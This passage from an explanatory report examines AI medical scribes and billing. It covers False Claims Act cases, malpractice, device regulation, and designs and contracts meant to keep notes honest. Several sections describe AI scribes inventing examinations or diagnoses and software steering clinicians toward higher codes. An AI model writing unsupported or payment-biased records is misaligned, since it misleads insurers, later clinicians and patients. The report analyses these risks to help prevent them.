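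The main objection to penalizing a sudden rise in codes is that the rise doesn't show whether the new codes are wrong. A practice that had undercoded for years would lose money for correcting its notes, while one that had always exaggerated would lose nothing. A practice could also avoid the penalty by raising its codes slowly.

Lowering the price for everyone would also cut payments to clinics that always coded accurately, and those with the most complex patients would lose the most. If typical clinics now bill 60 percent of visits as 99214 instead of 50 percent, cutting its price from $135 to $128.33 would bring their average payment back to $115. But an accurate clinic whose patients need a 99214 at 80 percent of visits would lose about $53,000 a year on 10,000 visits.

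PHTI also suggests revaluing services to reflect AI's effect on the time and effort they take. If a scribe writes the note, the price of a visit should arguably include less pay for the doctor's writing time. But estimates of the time saved are too far apart to set a price. PHTI puts the saving at about two hours per physician per year, while the five-institution study found 16 minutes a day, or about 59 hours over 220 working days. A lower price would also underpay doctors who still write their own notes. The cost of the software might justify a higher price, since RVUs include a practice's expenses.

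For Medicare Advantage, MedPAC has urged Congress and CMS to do more about coding intensity. Raising the flat 5.9 percent reduction would be the simplest step, but it would be unfair to plans that code modestly. Adjusting each plan's payments separately would be fairer, but CMS would need reliable estimates of every plan's coding.

Insurers warn that lower payments would force them to cut benefits, but the evidence is mixed. KFF notes that some insurers blamed the newer risk model when they scaled back their plans, but MedPAC found that the money available for extra benefits still reached a record in 2026.

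Dai and colleagues want regulators to make insurers' downcoding criteria public and open to appeal. This would help doctors find mistakes, but software could also use the criteria to write notes that satisfy them.

A deeper reform would make payment depend less on documentation. Pennic (2026), in *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*, reports that PHTI blames fee-for-service incentives for AI's effect on billing. An insurer could pay a clinic a fixed amount per patient, or one price for most office visits, as CMS planned in 2018.

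The objection is that the clinic would earn the same for a patient with a sore throat as for one with five chronic diseases, so it could make more money by keeping visits short or avoiding sick patients. To prevent this, the insurer could pay more for sicker patients, but then the clinic's income would again depend on the diagnoses in its notes, as in Medicare Advantage.

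## Who is answerable when an AI-drafted note supports a false bill?

Insurers usually respond to doubtful coding by paying less. If a false note supports a bill to a federal program, the bill can also lead to a fraud case under the False Claims Act, the main federal civil law against defrauding the government. The act covers Medicare, Medicaid and Medicare Advantage. Commercial insurers have to rely mainly on their contracts and state law.

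### What the False Claims Act requires

Under the False Claims Act, a person is liable for knowingly submitting a false claim, causing someone else to submit one, or making a false record that matters to such a claim. Suppose a doctor only renews a patient's blood pressure drug, but the AI scribe writes "diabetes addressed" in the note and the practice bills Medicare for code 99214 instead of 99213. The claim is false even though the code matches the note.

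"Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and it doesn't require intent to defraud. A federal appeals court held in a 1999 construction case that "mere negligence" and innocent mistakes don't create liability, in a passage reproduced by the legal research service Alexi. In a 2023 case against the pharmacy operator SuperValu, the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant believed at the time. A health system that thought its codes were too high can't avoid liability by having its lawyers later find a reading of the rules that would have allowed them.

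The falsehood also has to be material, meaning it tends to influence payment. A false "diabetes addressed" is material because it raises the visit level. An invented foot examination in the same note probably isn't, though it could still mislead the next doctor.

A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The penalty has been $14,308 to $28,619 since July 2025, according to Sidley Austin's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties* (2025). Medicare pays 80 percent of the $40 difference between 99213 and 99214, so it would lose about $3,200 on 100 false claims like the one above. Triple damages would be about $9,600, and the penalties would add between $1.4 million and $2.9 million. Most defendants settle for much less than the maximum. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes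 a longstanding Justice Department policy of not seeking penalties in settlements, to encourage cooperation.

### The clinician who signs an unread draft

Dan Silverboard, a health care lawyer quoted in *Your AI scribe is saving you time* (Shryock, 2026), thinks a central risk is that clinicians approve notes without checking that they reflect the visit. Whether this violates the False Claims Act depends on what the clinician knew and how they usually worked.

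| What the clinician did | How a court might treat it |
|---|---|
| Read the draft but missed one false line | Negligence at most, which is not enough |
| Signed hundreds of drafts within seconds of opening them | Evidence of reckless disregard |
| Heard from a coder that drafts kept adding "diabetes addressed," and chose not to look | Deliberate ignorance |
| Noticed the false line and signed anyway | Actual knowledge |

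No court appears to have applied the False Claims Act to an AI-drafted note, so lawyers are predicting how such cases will be argued. The law firm O'Melveny tells companies to expect the government and whistleblowers to argue that AI output was "accepted without meaningful physician review."

A signature is supposed to show that a physician reviewed the note. But Shryock reports that a one-click "note reviewed" box increasingly looks like weak evidence of review, and that UCSF has no technical way to confirm that a physician read a note before signing it. An average progress note at Sutter is about 6,000 characters long and takes roughly four minutes to read in full. A doctor with 20 visits a day would need more than 80 minutes to read every note, but scribes saved clinicians only 16 minutes a day in the five-institution study. Doctors can skim text they typed themselves, but many must also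 be skimming text they didn't type.

Clinicians may also become less attentive when the drafts are good. Robert Wachter, who chairs UCSF's department of medicine, said that, being human, he would not be fully attentive to the fiftieth note after 49 perfect ones.

An employed doctor often doesn't choose the final billing code or receive the payment. In the two settlements described next, the government pursued the organizations, and in one case an owner, rather than the doctors who signed the notes.

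### The health system that doesn't check

University of Colorado Health (UCHealth) agreed to pay $23 million in 2024 over a rule in its billing for emergency visits. According to the Justice Department's *UCHealth Agrees to Pay $23M to Resolve Allegations of Fraudulent Billing*, for stays of at least an hour, its hospitals automatically used the highest code, 99285, if staff had checked a patient's vital signs more times than the number of hours the patient was there. So a patient who spent three hours there with a sprained ankle and had four checks would have had the same code as someone who needed far more of the hospital's resources.

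The government alleged that UCHealth knew the rule didn't reflect the resources it used. Medicare had also identified UCHealth as a "high outlier" for this code, according to Arnold & Porter's *Beware of Automated or AI-Generated Billing Coding to Government Healthcare Programs* (2024). The settlement did not establish liability, and the rule was far simpler than a language model. But a health system whose AI scribe raises its visit levels could receive the same kind of warning, and would then find it harder to claim it was unaware of the problem.

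A health system that audits a sample after its codes rise, and finds the new codes accurate, has a good defense. If it finds errors, it has to repay the money. The act's rule on deliberate ignorance removes much of the protection a system might gain by not auditing, and the act also covers keeping an overpayment. Medicare gives providers 60 days to return an overpayment after identifying it, with extra time for a good-faith investigation. Gibson Dunn reports that in May 2026 a psychiatric hospital operator, its founder and two executives agreed to pay $32 million over allegations that they kept payments the company's own consultants had identified as overpayments.

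Some coding vendors advertise that insurers accept more than 98 percent of their customers' claims without correction. McGuireWoods' *AI-Assisted Billing Could Create FCA Pitfalls* (2026) warns that this figure is "not a compliance safe harbor," for much the same reason that an unchanged denial rate proves little.

Outsiders can spot a change in coding as well. The act lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. The UCHealth whistleblower received $3.91 million. More of these suits now come from data miners, who search public government data for unusual billing. They have filed more than 45 percent of whistleblower suits since fiscal year 2024, according to the Justice Department. In April 2026, the department invited them to explain their methods to its fraud lawyers. A data miner can see that a clinic's 99214s jumped, but not whether its patients needed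 them, so clinics that code accurately may have to defend themselves too.

### The vendor whose tool suggests the code

A vendor can be liable for causing a false bill even if it doesn't send the bill. The most relevant ruling came in *Schieber v. Holy Redeemer* (2024), a whistleblower suit involving Homecare Homebase, which makes software for home care companies. According to Arnold & Porter's *“Upcoding” in the Code* (2024), the software allegedly displayed a prompt after a clinician entered 12 therapy visits as necessary. The prompt showed that the next payment level began at 14 visits and included the question, "Are further edits needed?" It allegedly appeared again if the clinician declined to add visits.

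The company argued that its prompts contained only true statements about payment thresholds, but the federal district court in New Jersey let the case continue. It noted that the prompts pointed only toward higher payment and appeared after the clinician had made a medical judgment. A company can be liable if its conduct was a "substantial factor" in the false claims. The court ruled only that the allegations, if true, would be enough to support liability, and did not find that the software had caused fraud.

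A coding-aware scribe looks much like the software in the whistleblower's case if it shows a doctor which extra phrase would raise the visit to billing code 99214 and repeats the message after the doctor declines. It looks quite different if it prompts the doctor to record whether diabetes is at goal, regardless of how the answer would affect the bill. The whistleblower also cited marketing that presented the software as a way to raise revenue. A plaintiff could make a similar point about a scribe vendor whose fee depends on a health system's margin, though such a fee wouldn't show that any code was false.

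The case of Vohra, a company that treats wounds in nursing homes, is closer to AI note-writing. Vohra and its owner agreed to pay $45 million in November 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M*. In a complaint quoted in Physicians Practice's *Recent False Claims Act settlement highlights emerging area of risk* (2025), the government alleged that until April 2023, Vohra's record software offered one option for removing dead tissue, "debridement," and billed every case as the most expensive surgical kind. The software also allegedly added pre-programmed phrases, such as "with clean surgical technique," that read like the doctor's own observations.

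Vohra allegedly designed its software to create false support for its bills. It settled, and the government's claims remain allegations. An independent organization will review Vohra's billing claims and software for five years. A language model can produce the same kind of false support without anyone programming it to, which makes knowledge harder to prove. A scribe vendor whose model sometimes invents an examination hasn't designed it to support false bills, but the vendor's position gets worse if it ignores customers' reports of the problem.

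### Practice Fusion and Pieces

The strongest action against a records vendor concerned prescriptions. Practice Fusion, whose software showed alerts to doctors during visits, asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The drug company's marketing department helped design it. In 2020, Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks and agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. The payment also covered civil allegations about other drug companies and about how Practice Fusion got its software certified. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* calls the case the first criminal action against such a vendor.

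This is a clear example of apparent medical advice with a hidden purpose. It would be a close precedent if a drug company or insurer paid a scribe vendor to suggest particular diagnoses. It is a weaker precedent when a hospital buys software to raise its own revenue, because no outside company is paying to influence the doctor.

Texas used consumer protection law against Pieces Technologies, which sells AI-generated hospital summaries. Pieces had advertised "critical" and "severe" hallucination rates below 0.001 percent, or 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that these figures were probably inaccurate. In the 2024 settlement, Pieces paid nothing and denied wrongdoing, but agreed to make clearer disclosures about how it describes its products' performance and how they could cause harm, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations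 of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

A serious error rate below 1 in 100,000 is very hard to establish. If the rate is per summary, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 summaries in a row without finding one serious error to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is that low. The settlement helps hospitals judge a vendor's claims, but it doesn't compensate a patient whose summary was wrong.

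### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public False Claims Act case against the maker or user of an AI scribe. The closest official guidance is the Justice Department's *DOJ-HHS False Claims Act Working Group*, which in July 2025 named as an enforcement priority the manipulation of electronic health records to drive inappropriate use of Medicare services. A scribe set up to add unsupported diagnoses could arguably fall under that priority or another of the group's priorities, Medicare Advantage. Medical Economics (2026) warns that documentation prompts and templated coding can attract investigators when they produce unusual billing patterns.

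The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that nobody is investigating, because whistleblower cases begin under seal and often stay secret for years. The known suits over AI scribes mostly concern consent to recording. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) describes one such suit, against a children's hospital in Ohio.

### When the same note misleads care

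A clinician can be liable for malpractice if their care fell below the accepted standard and harmed the patient. Ordinary carelessness can be enough, so a doctor who honestly misses one false line could lose a malpractice case over a note that wouldn't violate the False Claims Act. A false billing phrase that changes nobody's treatment could violate the Act but wouldn't support a malpractice suit, because it didn't injure the patient.

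Suppose a doctor signs a note with the false aspirin allergy from the scribe comparison above, and a colleague later withholds aspirin during the patient's heart attack. The patient's lawyer would have to show that the first doctor should have caught the error and that aspirin would have made a difference. The colleague might also be at fault for not asking about the allergy. If the clinic has deleted the recording, neither side can prove what the patient said.

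Small talk can cause errors too. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing – The AI Scribe* describes a patient who says the family has been exhausted with the kids lately, which the software may record as the patient reporting fatigue. Sarah Matt, a physician quoted by Shryock, says such errors survive review because clinicians catch the ones that look wrong but sign the ones that look right.

According to Shryock, in nearly every scenario the physician who signed the note is liable and the vendor isn't. Some lawyers apply the "captain of the ship" doctrine, which holds the doctor in charge responsible for errors they could have caught. In *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, Brady (2026) found no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, but Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, cautioned that this "doesn't mean there are zero."

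### What medical device rules cover

US law largely exempts these tools from medical device regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for administrative support, including billing, and some record-keeping software. It also excludes software that gives clinicians recommendations, if they can review the reasons for themselves and the software doesn't analyze medical images or signals. A scribe that only organizes what people said, or a tool that turns a signed note into codes, therefore generally needs no review by the Food and Drug Administration.

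The status of a tool that suggests heart failure because of an old scan is less clear. If it reads the written report and displays the relevant sentence, it may qualify for the exclusion. If it interprets the scan itself, it is probably a device. A vendor might also present the suggestion as billing help, which would make it look administrative even though a doctor could start treatment because of it.

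England has a lower threshold for treating these products as medical devices. NHS England's guidance on ambient scribes treats products that use generative AI to summarize a consultation as likely medical devices, which must have at least class I status. Class I is the lowest-risk class, and most manufacturers of class I devices declare that they meet the rules without an outside check, so the status doesn't mean that anyone independent has tested the notes.

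Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, does not treat an AI scribe as a medical device if it only transcribes and summarizes, but usually does if it proposes a diagnosis or treatment the clinician didn't mention. If the doctor said only that a patient's kidneys were "slightly below normal" and the scribe wrote "stage 3a chronic kidney disease," the scribe could count as a medical device even if the diagnosis was correct.

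### Should vendors carry more of the liability?

The best argument for shifting liability to vendors is that they can find errors that no single clinician can. Suppose an AI scribe drops the word "no" from a symptom in one note in 10,000. A doctor who signs 3,000 notes a year will see the error about once every three years, and may not recognize it. A vendor that drafts 3 million notes a year will produce it about 300 times a year, and can fix it for everyone. But Shryock reports that vendor contracts typically limit the company's liability for documentation errors. This gives vendors less financial reason to look for them.

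Many clinicians also had no say in choosing the software. Matt, who makes this point, still thinks clinicians are responsible for whatever they sign, whether a resident, a nurse practitioner or AI wrote it.

Unlike the clinician, though, the vendor wasn't in the room, and it often can't know whether someone examined the patient's feet without saying so aloud. If vendors paid for every mistake, clinicians would have less reason to read the drafts. Vendors might also protect themselves by adding so many warnings and "possible" diagnoses that the notes became less useful to the next reader. They would raise prices to cover their liability insurance, and a small company could go out of business before a patient's case reached court.

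It can also be hard to determine who caused an error. The vendor supplies the model, but a health system may choose the template, and a clinician may add a false phrase while editing. If nobody kept the draft or the recording, a rule that assigns liability by cause would be hard to apply.

Dividing responsibility by what each party could have discovered seems fairer than making one party pay for everything. The clinician should answer for documenting an examination they know never happened, the health system for ignoring a jump in its billing codes, and the vendor for a recurring flaw or a prompt that pushes only toward higher payment. The *Schieber* ruling suggests that the False Claims Act can already apply to such a prompt. The act does much less about a vendor's careless mistakes because negligence isn't enough for liability, and the vendor's contract may leave the clinic to pay for them.

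## How should these systems be designed?

A health system can lower the risk of a false bill by choosing software that makes false entries harder to create and easier to notice. The case for most of the designs below rests on incentives and professional experience rather than trials.

The most detailed rules are in AHIMA and ACDIS's *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026). AHIMA is an association for people who manage health records, and ACDIS is one for documentation specialists. The guidelines cover queries, the questions that staff or software put to a clinician to clarify a note. A message counts as a query if it offers a specific diagnosis or wording for a specific patient's visit, whatever the vendor calls it. The guidelines apply the same standards to AI prompts and "nudges" as to questions from people, but they aren't legally binding.

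### Keeping payment out of the first draft

One way to keep billing from influencing the note is to draft it without payment information. The scribe receives the conversation and the relevant parts of the chart, but not the patient's insurer, the billing rules or the price of a diagnosis. Once the clinician has signed the note, a separate coding tool uses it to suggest codes but can't edit it. If the tool needs more detail, it must prompt the clinician, who can add a dated answer to the record.

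For the woman with diabetes, the scribe would write "kidney function mildly reduced," which is close to what the doctor said. The coding tool could then prompt the doctor to explain the two low eGFR readings, and the doctor could diagnose stage 3a chronic kidney disease or wait for the next test. An auditor could later see that the diagnosis came from the doctor's response to a prompt. If the diagnosis had appeared in the scribe's first draft, the signed note wouldn't show where it came from.

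Plain scribes such as Alberta's already draft notes without coding them. The main objection is KLAS's warning that "coding-naive" tools lead to denials and rework. But a practice can recover much of the lost revenue by having the tool ask the doctor about missing details. Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 visits, the draft omits a true phrase that would support billing code 99214, and that these omissions lose the practice about $2,000 in total. If the tool asks only about those 50 visits and each question takes the doctor two minutes, the questions bring in about $20 a minute, compared with less than $5 a minute for an ordinary half-hour visit. But if the tool has to ask about 500 visits to find those 50, the questions bring in only $2 a minute, and the practice would earn more if the doctor saw another patient.

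Payment can still influence the draft in other ways. Billing staff may have written the template, and the language model has probably learned billing rules from its training data. A vendor may also choose between two versions of its model based on which one leads to higher billing codes. The vendor therefore has to keep billing results out of product development as well as each draft.

### Linking each statement to its source

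A scribe can link every statement in the draft to its source, so that the clinician can click on "stop ibuprofen" and see the doctor's words in the transcript. Some links have to point to the chart instead. Nobody said "stage 3a" during the visit, so that phrase would need links to the two lab results.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* suggests that buyers ask whether clinicians can review the transcript after the software has produced the note, and whether the transcript shows who said what. They should also ask whether the software takes its summary directly from the transcript or combines information into new statements. Combined statements are harder to check because one sentence may depend on several remarks. AHIMA and ACDIS apply a similar rule to queries, which should give the location in the record of each piece of clinical evidence.

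Checking every statement's link to its source would take too long. If a note has 30 statements and each takes five seconds to check, a doctor with 20 visits would spend 50 minutes a day checking them, about three times as long as scribes saved clinicians in the five-institution study. Checking four statements per note would take less than seven minutes a day. The software could pick out for checking the statements that have no source and the few that affect treatment or payment.

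A link from a statement in the note to its source shows where the statement came from, but not that the source supports it. If an interpreter made a mistake, the false statement in the note would still link correctly to the interpreter's words. Facts that the scribe left out have no links, so clinicians who rely on links may become worse at noticing omissions. Links to the transcript also stop working when the health system deletes the transcript, unless the software saves the quoted words with the note.

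### When may the software suggest a diagnosis?

AHIMA and ACDIS reject "mining," which means searching old records for diagnoses to bring into the current visit when nothing in the current record prompted the search. Old records can support a query but can't be its only basis. An old scan alone wouldn't justify suggesting heart failure to the woman's doctor. If she also had swollen ankles and the doctor prescribed a diuretic, the tool could cite the scan, the swelling and the prescription.

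This rule is weaker than it sounds because the trigger can be any symptom, drug or finding that a reasonable professional would see as potentially related to the old condition. Swollen ankles, for example, could count even though they have many causes. AHIMA and ACDIS add that nobody should send a query about a diagnosis that wouldn't meet the coding rules even if the clinician documented it. A stricter tool would also require evidence that the clinician acted on the condition, such as by ordering a test, changing a drug or giving advice. The woman's kidney disease would meet this requirement because her doctor told her to stop ibuprofen and ordered a kidney panel.

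Requiring such evidence would also reduce the number of prompts. ACP Hospitalist's *Do documentation improvement queries help* (2022) described AI tools that flagged large numbers of "potential conditions" in every hospital patient's record, so specialists sent clinicians more queries. Some hospitals made this worse by setting targets for the share of cases their specialists should query, such as 35 percent.

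A strict rule may leave a real disease forgotten. If the old scan matters, the doctor should hear about it whether or not heart failure affects payment. The software could send a clinical reminder that gives the medical reason and has no link to coding. A vendor could disguise billing prompts as these reminders, so a buyer should check whether reminders also appear for conditions that bring no extra payment.

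### Suggestions that lower the bill

AHIMA and ACDIS warn that a tool's settings or training data can introduce "directional bias." They also describe queries to doctors that can remove a diagnosis. In one example, the record lists acute respiratory failure, but the patient was breathing 12 times a minute without using extra muscles. The doctor can answer that the diagnosis has been ruled out. Another query is about whether an acute kidney injury still on the problem list has resolved.

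Suppose a practice has 100 visits. It billed 20 of them as 99213 when they should have been 99214, and made the opposite error on 10 others. One tool finds 90 percent of the codes that are too low and none that are too high. Another finds 90 percent of both kinds.

| | Codes too low | Codes too high | Net effect on payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 20 | 10 | $404 underpaid |
| Tool that only raises codes | 2 | 10 | $323 overpaid |
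| Tool that corrects both ways | 2 | 1 | $40 underpaid |

The one-way tool reduces the number of coding errors from 30 to 12, and every change it suggests is correct. But because it leaves every overpayment in place, it turns a net underpayment into a net overpayment. A vendor could still truthfully advertise that the tool improves accuracy.

The two-way tool in this example suggests 18 increases and 9 reductions. These counts don't need to be equal, as long as the tool applies the same standard of evidence to both kinds of suggestion.

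Health systems have some reason to want reductions themselves. Carmen Titleman, who runs coding and compliance at Piedmont Health in Atlanta, said in the HFMA discussion that avoiding overcoding matters because "you want to make sure you're not overpaying your providers." This restraint is weak if the insurer's extra payment covers the doctor's share.

A hospital may also avoid asking doctors about doubtful diagnoses because their answers could help an auditor. AHIMA and ACDIS say that a doctor's answer shouldn't, on its own, be grounds for taking back a payment. That position suits hospitals, which employ many of the two groups' members, but it also removes one reason for hospitals to avoid asking.

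### What the clinician sees and accepts

A clinician can judge a suggestion better if the software shows the evidence without interpreting it. AHIMA and ACDIS want a query to give a heart rate of 120 rather than the word "tachycardia," and a hemoglobin of 10 rather than "anemia." The query shouldn't highlight a preferred answer, and it must never mention the effect on payment.

A billing prompt can follow that last rule and still be open about its purpose, because the clinician can know that a question concerns coding without knowing which answer pays more. For example, AHIMA and ACDIS approve of the title "CDI provider query - respiratory status," which shows a hospital doctor that the question comes from clinical documentation integrity (CDI) staff without suggesting a diagnosis. An AI prompt could be labeled "coding question," and the system could record the effect on payment in a log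 that auditors can see but the clinician can't.

The AHIMA and ACDIS guidelines leave room for subtler pressure. They allow a query to name only one diagnosis as long as the clinician can also choose "other" and explain, so the clinician can agree with one click but must type to disagree. A fairer prompt would make "no additional diagnosis" just as easy to choose. The guidelines do forbid repeating a query just to overturn an answer when there is no new evidence, which Homecare Homebase's software allegedly did.

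A scribe's draft can arguably be a query too under their definition. If the doctor said "slightly below normal" and the draft reads "stage 3a chronic kidney disease," the software has suggested a diagnosis, but as finished text with no alternatives.

Dai and colleagues want health systems to disable automatic acceptance and require active review of diagnoses and billing elements. A suggested diagnosis would stay out of the note until the clinician accepted it, rather than staying in unless the clinician deleted it. A clinician in a hurry would leave out some true diagnoses but add fewer false ones. This protection disappears if the software offers an "accept all" button or if clinicians click "yes" out of habit.

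### Labels for AI-drafted text

Dai and colleagues suggest that policymakers and large health systems require disclosure of which content AI drafted. The record could mark each passage as drafted by AI, edited, typed by the clinician or imported from elsewhere. A doctor who saw that nobody had edited an AI-drafted examination finding might check it before relying on it. The label would not show whether anyone had reviewed the passage, since a clinician may have read it carefully and found nothing to correct.

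PHTI proposes a different label, which would tell insurers and regulators when AI generated or supported the codes. Researchers could then identify which hospitals used AI, which wasn't possible in the Blue Cross research. But an insurer could use the label to choose claims to downcode, which would give clinics that code accurately a reason to hide their use of AI. The label would also become less informative as adoption spread, because almost every claim would have it.

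Patients need plainer disclosure. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that NHS England doesn't require explicit consent for using a scribe in a patient's own care, but treats transparency as essential. NHS England suggests telling patients beforehand what the software records, what it produces, who will use the output and how the organization will store it, and giving them a chance to object. In the United States, an accurate list of who will use the output would include the insurer.

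### One note or two?

A health system could also give the next clinician a short summary and send the insurer a separate billing document. The summary of the diabetes visit might need only 30 words. The billing document would contain the minutes spent, the data the doctor reviewed and the status of each problem. This could reduce note bloat, although Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025) point out in *AI Scribes in Health Care* that the effect of scribes on redundant text was still unknown.

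Writing separate documents for care and billing would remove the restraint in the two-audience model, because clinicians wouldn't read the billing document. The two documents can also contradict each other, and a patient who read only the summary wouldn't know what the insurer had been told.

A compromise is to produce a clinical view and a billing view from one checked set of facts. The software lists what it found in the conversation and chart, with the source of each item, and the clinician corrects and confirms the list once. Each view can then use different items from the list, but neither can add a fact or make one sound more certain than it does in the list.

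| Confirmed fact | Clinical view | Billing view |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, A1c 7.6 percent, target below 7 | Included | Included |
| Stage 3a chronic kidney disease | Included | Included |
| Doctor advised stopping ibuprofen because of the kidneys | Included | Included, as evidence that the doctor acted |
| Doctor read the eye doctor's letter, which reported no damage | "No eye damage" | "Reviewed outside letter" |
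| Doctor spent 31 minutes | Left out | Included |

British rules already cover products that could supply such a list. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from the UK's medical device regulator, describes software that turns a conversation into structured data for a clinician to edit and confirm. Using one list for both care and billing would go beyond what it describes.

The middle course preserves the restraint on exaggeration only if every diagnosis in the billing view also appears in the clinical view. In the earlier heart failure example, honesty was the better choice because exaggerating would gain $420 but carry an expected loss of $600 from misleading later clinicians. If the clinical view hid the diagnosis from half of those clinicians, the expected loss would fall to $300, less than the gain from exaggerating. The minutes can safely stay in the billing view,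 because hiding them from clinicians removes little restraint on exaggerating them.

| Design | Text for the next clinician | Restraint on false diagnoses | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared note | Longest | Clinicians read what the insurer reads | Billing detail hides clinical detail |
| Two separate documents | Short | Little, apart from audits | The documents tell different stories |
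| Two views of one list | Short | Kept for diagnoses that both views show | A false item on the list corrupts both views |

Confirming the list of facts also takes time, and a clinician could approve 20 facts as carelessly as one long note. Agreement between the two views would not show that the facts are correct, because both views come from the same list.

Leung and colleagues mention that these systems could also produce patient-friendly summaries of the diagnosis, the plan and reasons to seek follow-up care. The same rule should apply to these summaries. The patient's version can explain chronic kidney disease gently, but it shouldn't describe her kidneys as "slightly below normal" while the insurer's version names a disease.

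### What to put in the contract

A careful design may not last if the contract rewards the vendor for higher bills. A flat fee per clinician avoids this, whereas Ambience has offered to tie its fees partly to margin improvement. The health system still has its own interest in revenue under a flat fee, but the vendor has less reason to share that interest. Dai and colleagues advise clinicians to judge vendors' claims by clinical and operational results, not by higher visit levels or more diagnoses.

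They also recommend clawbacks, under which the vendor returns money if insurers respond to higher coding by cutting payments. This protects the buyer from paying for a gain that disappears, but it makes the vendor's income depend on coding revenue again. The vendor would have a reason to avoid codes that insurers will challenge, but also to write notes that are harder to challenge. It would be better to base the refund on whether an independent audit finds unsupported codes.

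Another of their guardrails is to compare prices with low-cost scribes, so the buyer knows what it is paying for beyond transcription. A health system that pays $300 a month for each of 500 clinicians spends about $1.6 million a year more than Alberta's scribe would cost to run. Some of the difference pays for support and a direct connection to the patient's record, both of which Alberta's scribe lacked, and a health system that built its own scribe would have to pay staff to maintain it. The buyer should know whether the rest pays for higher billing codes.

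Dai and colleagues want buyers to protect their data rights and avoid depending on one vendor. In Alberta, the health system kept the audio, text and audit trails from 22,148 sessions on its own systems. Vaid and colleagues say the more than 2,800 hours of recordings can be used to check transcription accuracy. A health system whose vendor holds the recordings needs a contract that guarantees it access to them for audits.

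Buyers should test a scribe before they commit to it. NHS England allows pilots of up to four months and tells buyers to ask for evidence on errors and omissions, including checks by clinicians like those who will use the product. In four months, 20 clinicians with UCSF's typical workload would have nearly 10,000 visits, more than enough for the audit sample calculated earlier. The test should use the template the health system plans to use and include visits whose correct code is lower than the obvious one. Four months is too short to show how insurers will respond.

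Test results also become outdated when the vendor changes the model. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, tells health service boards to secure contract rights to monitor performance and audit compliance, including when the vendor updates its model. A buyer could rerun the same recorded visits after each update and pause the new version if visit levels rose without a reason.

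### Guidance and certification in England and the United States

Alongside its guidance, NHS England maintains a national registry, the *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, which lists 30 suppliers. Local organizations remain responsible for all assurance and purchasing decisions. Suppliers declare their own compliance, and the central team makes only preliminary checks that each submission is complete, according to a notice on the government procurement site Find a Tender. The registry makes it easier to find a supplier's evidence, but a listing doesn't mean that anyone has tested the notes. NHS England tells local organizations to collect and analyze monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

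HTN, a health technology news site, reported that the registry's requirements included registration as a class I medical device. On July 29, 2026, the MHRA decided that scribes are not medical devices if they only transcribe, summarize, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. The passage on AI summaries in NHS England's guidance, described earlier, still conflicts with this decision, but the MHRA is the regulator.

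In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians criticizes the decision as a departure from the earlier requirement for Class I status. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports objections from doctors and patient advocates that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. Class I status was a modest safeguard, but dropping it makes the clinician's review even more important.

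The MHRA's rule on codes favors a restrained design. A tool stays outside device regulation if it matches codes to terms that people used, but not if it also suggests its own diagnoses. In the diabetes visit, it could offer a code for reduced kidney function but couldn't deduce stage 3a disease. Even with a disclaimer, the same simple scribe becomes a medical device if its maker claims that it guides diagnosis and improves patients' outcomes.

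The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits hospitals, runs the main American scheme for certifying the use of AI in healthcare. It certifies organizations and does not validate individual products. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* describes standards for governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, and monitoring. Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) announced the first certification of a health system in July 2026.

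| | NHS England's guidance and registry | Joint Commission certification | AHIMA and ACDIS guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Scribes, their suppliers and NHS buyers | Health care organizations | Questions and prompts about documentation |
| Who checks | Suppliers certify themselves, and local buyers do the rest | The Joint Commission | Each organization audits its own prompts |
| Position on codes | Buyers should ask whether clinicians can review them | No certification of individual coding tools | No mention of payment and no leading questions |

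The federal government also certifies health record software, but it is reducing its certification requirements. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, from the health department's technology office (ONC), proposed removing 34 of the office's 60 certification criteria and dropping the requirement for AI "model cards," which describe how a model works and how developers tested it. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* confirms that the office is removing and revising requirements to cut developers' costs, but the rule's summary doesn't mention model cards.

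Dai and colleagues propose certifying tools that meet documentation standards, which would go further than the Joint Commission's program. A hospital can hold the Joint Commission's certificate and still use an AI scribe that tends to favor higher billing codes, so the hospital has to test for this itself.
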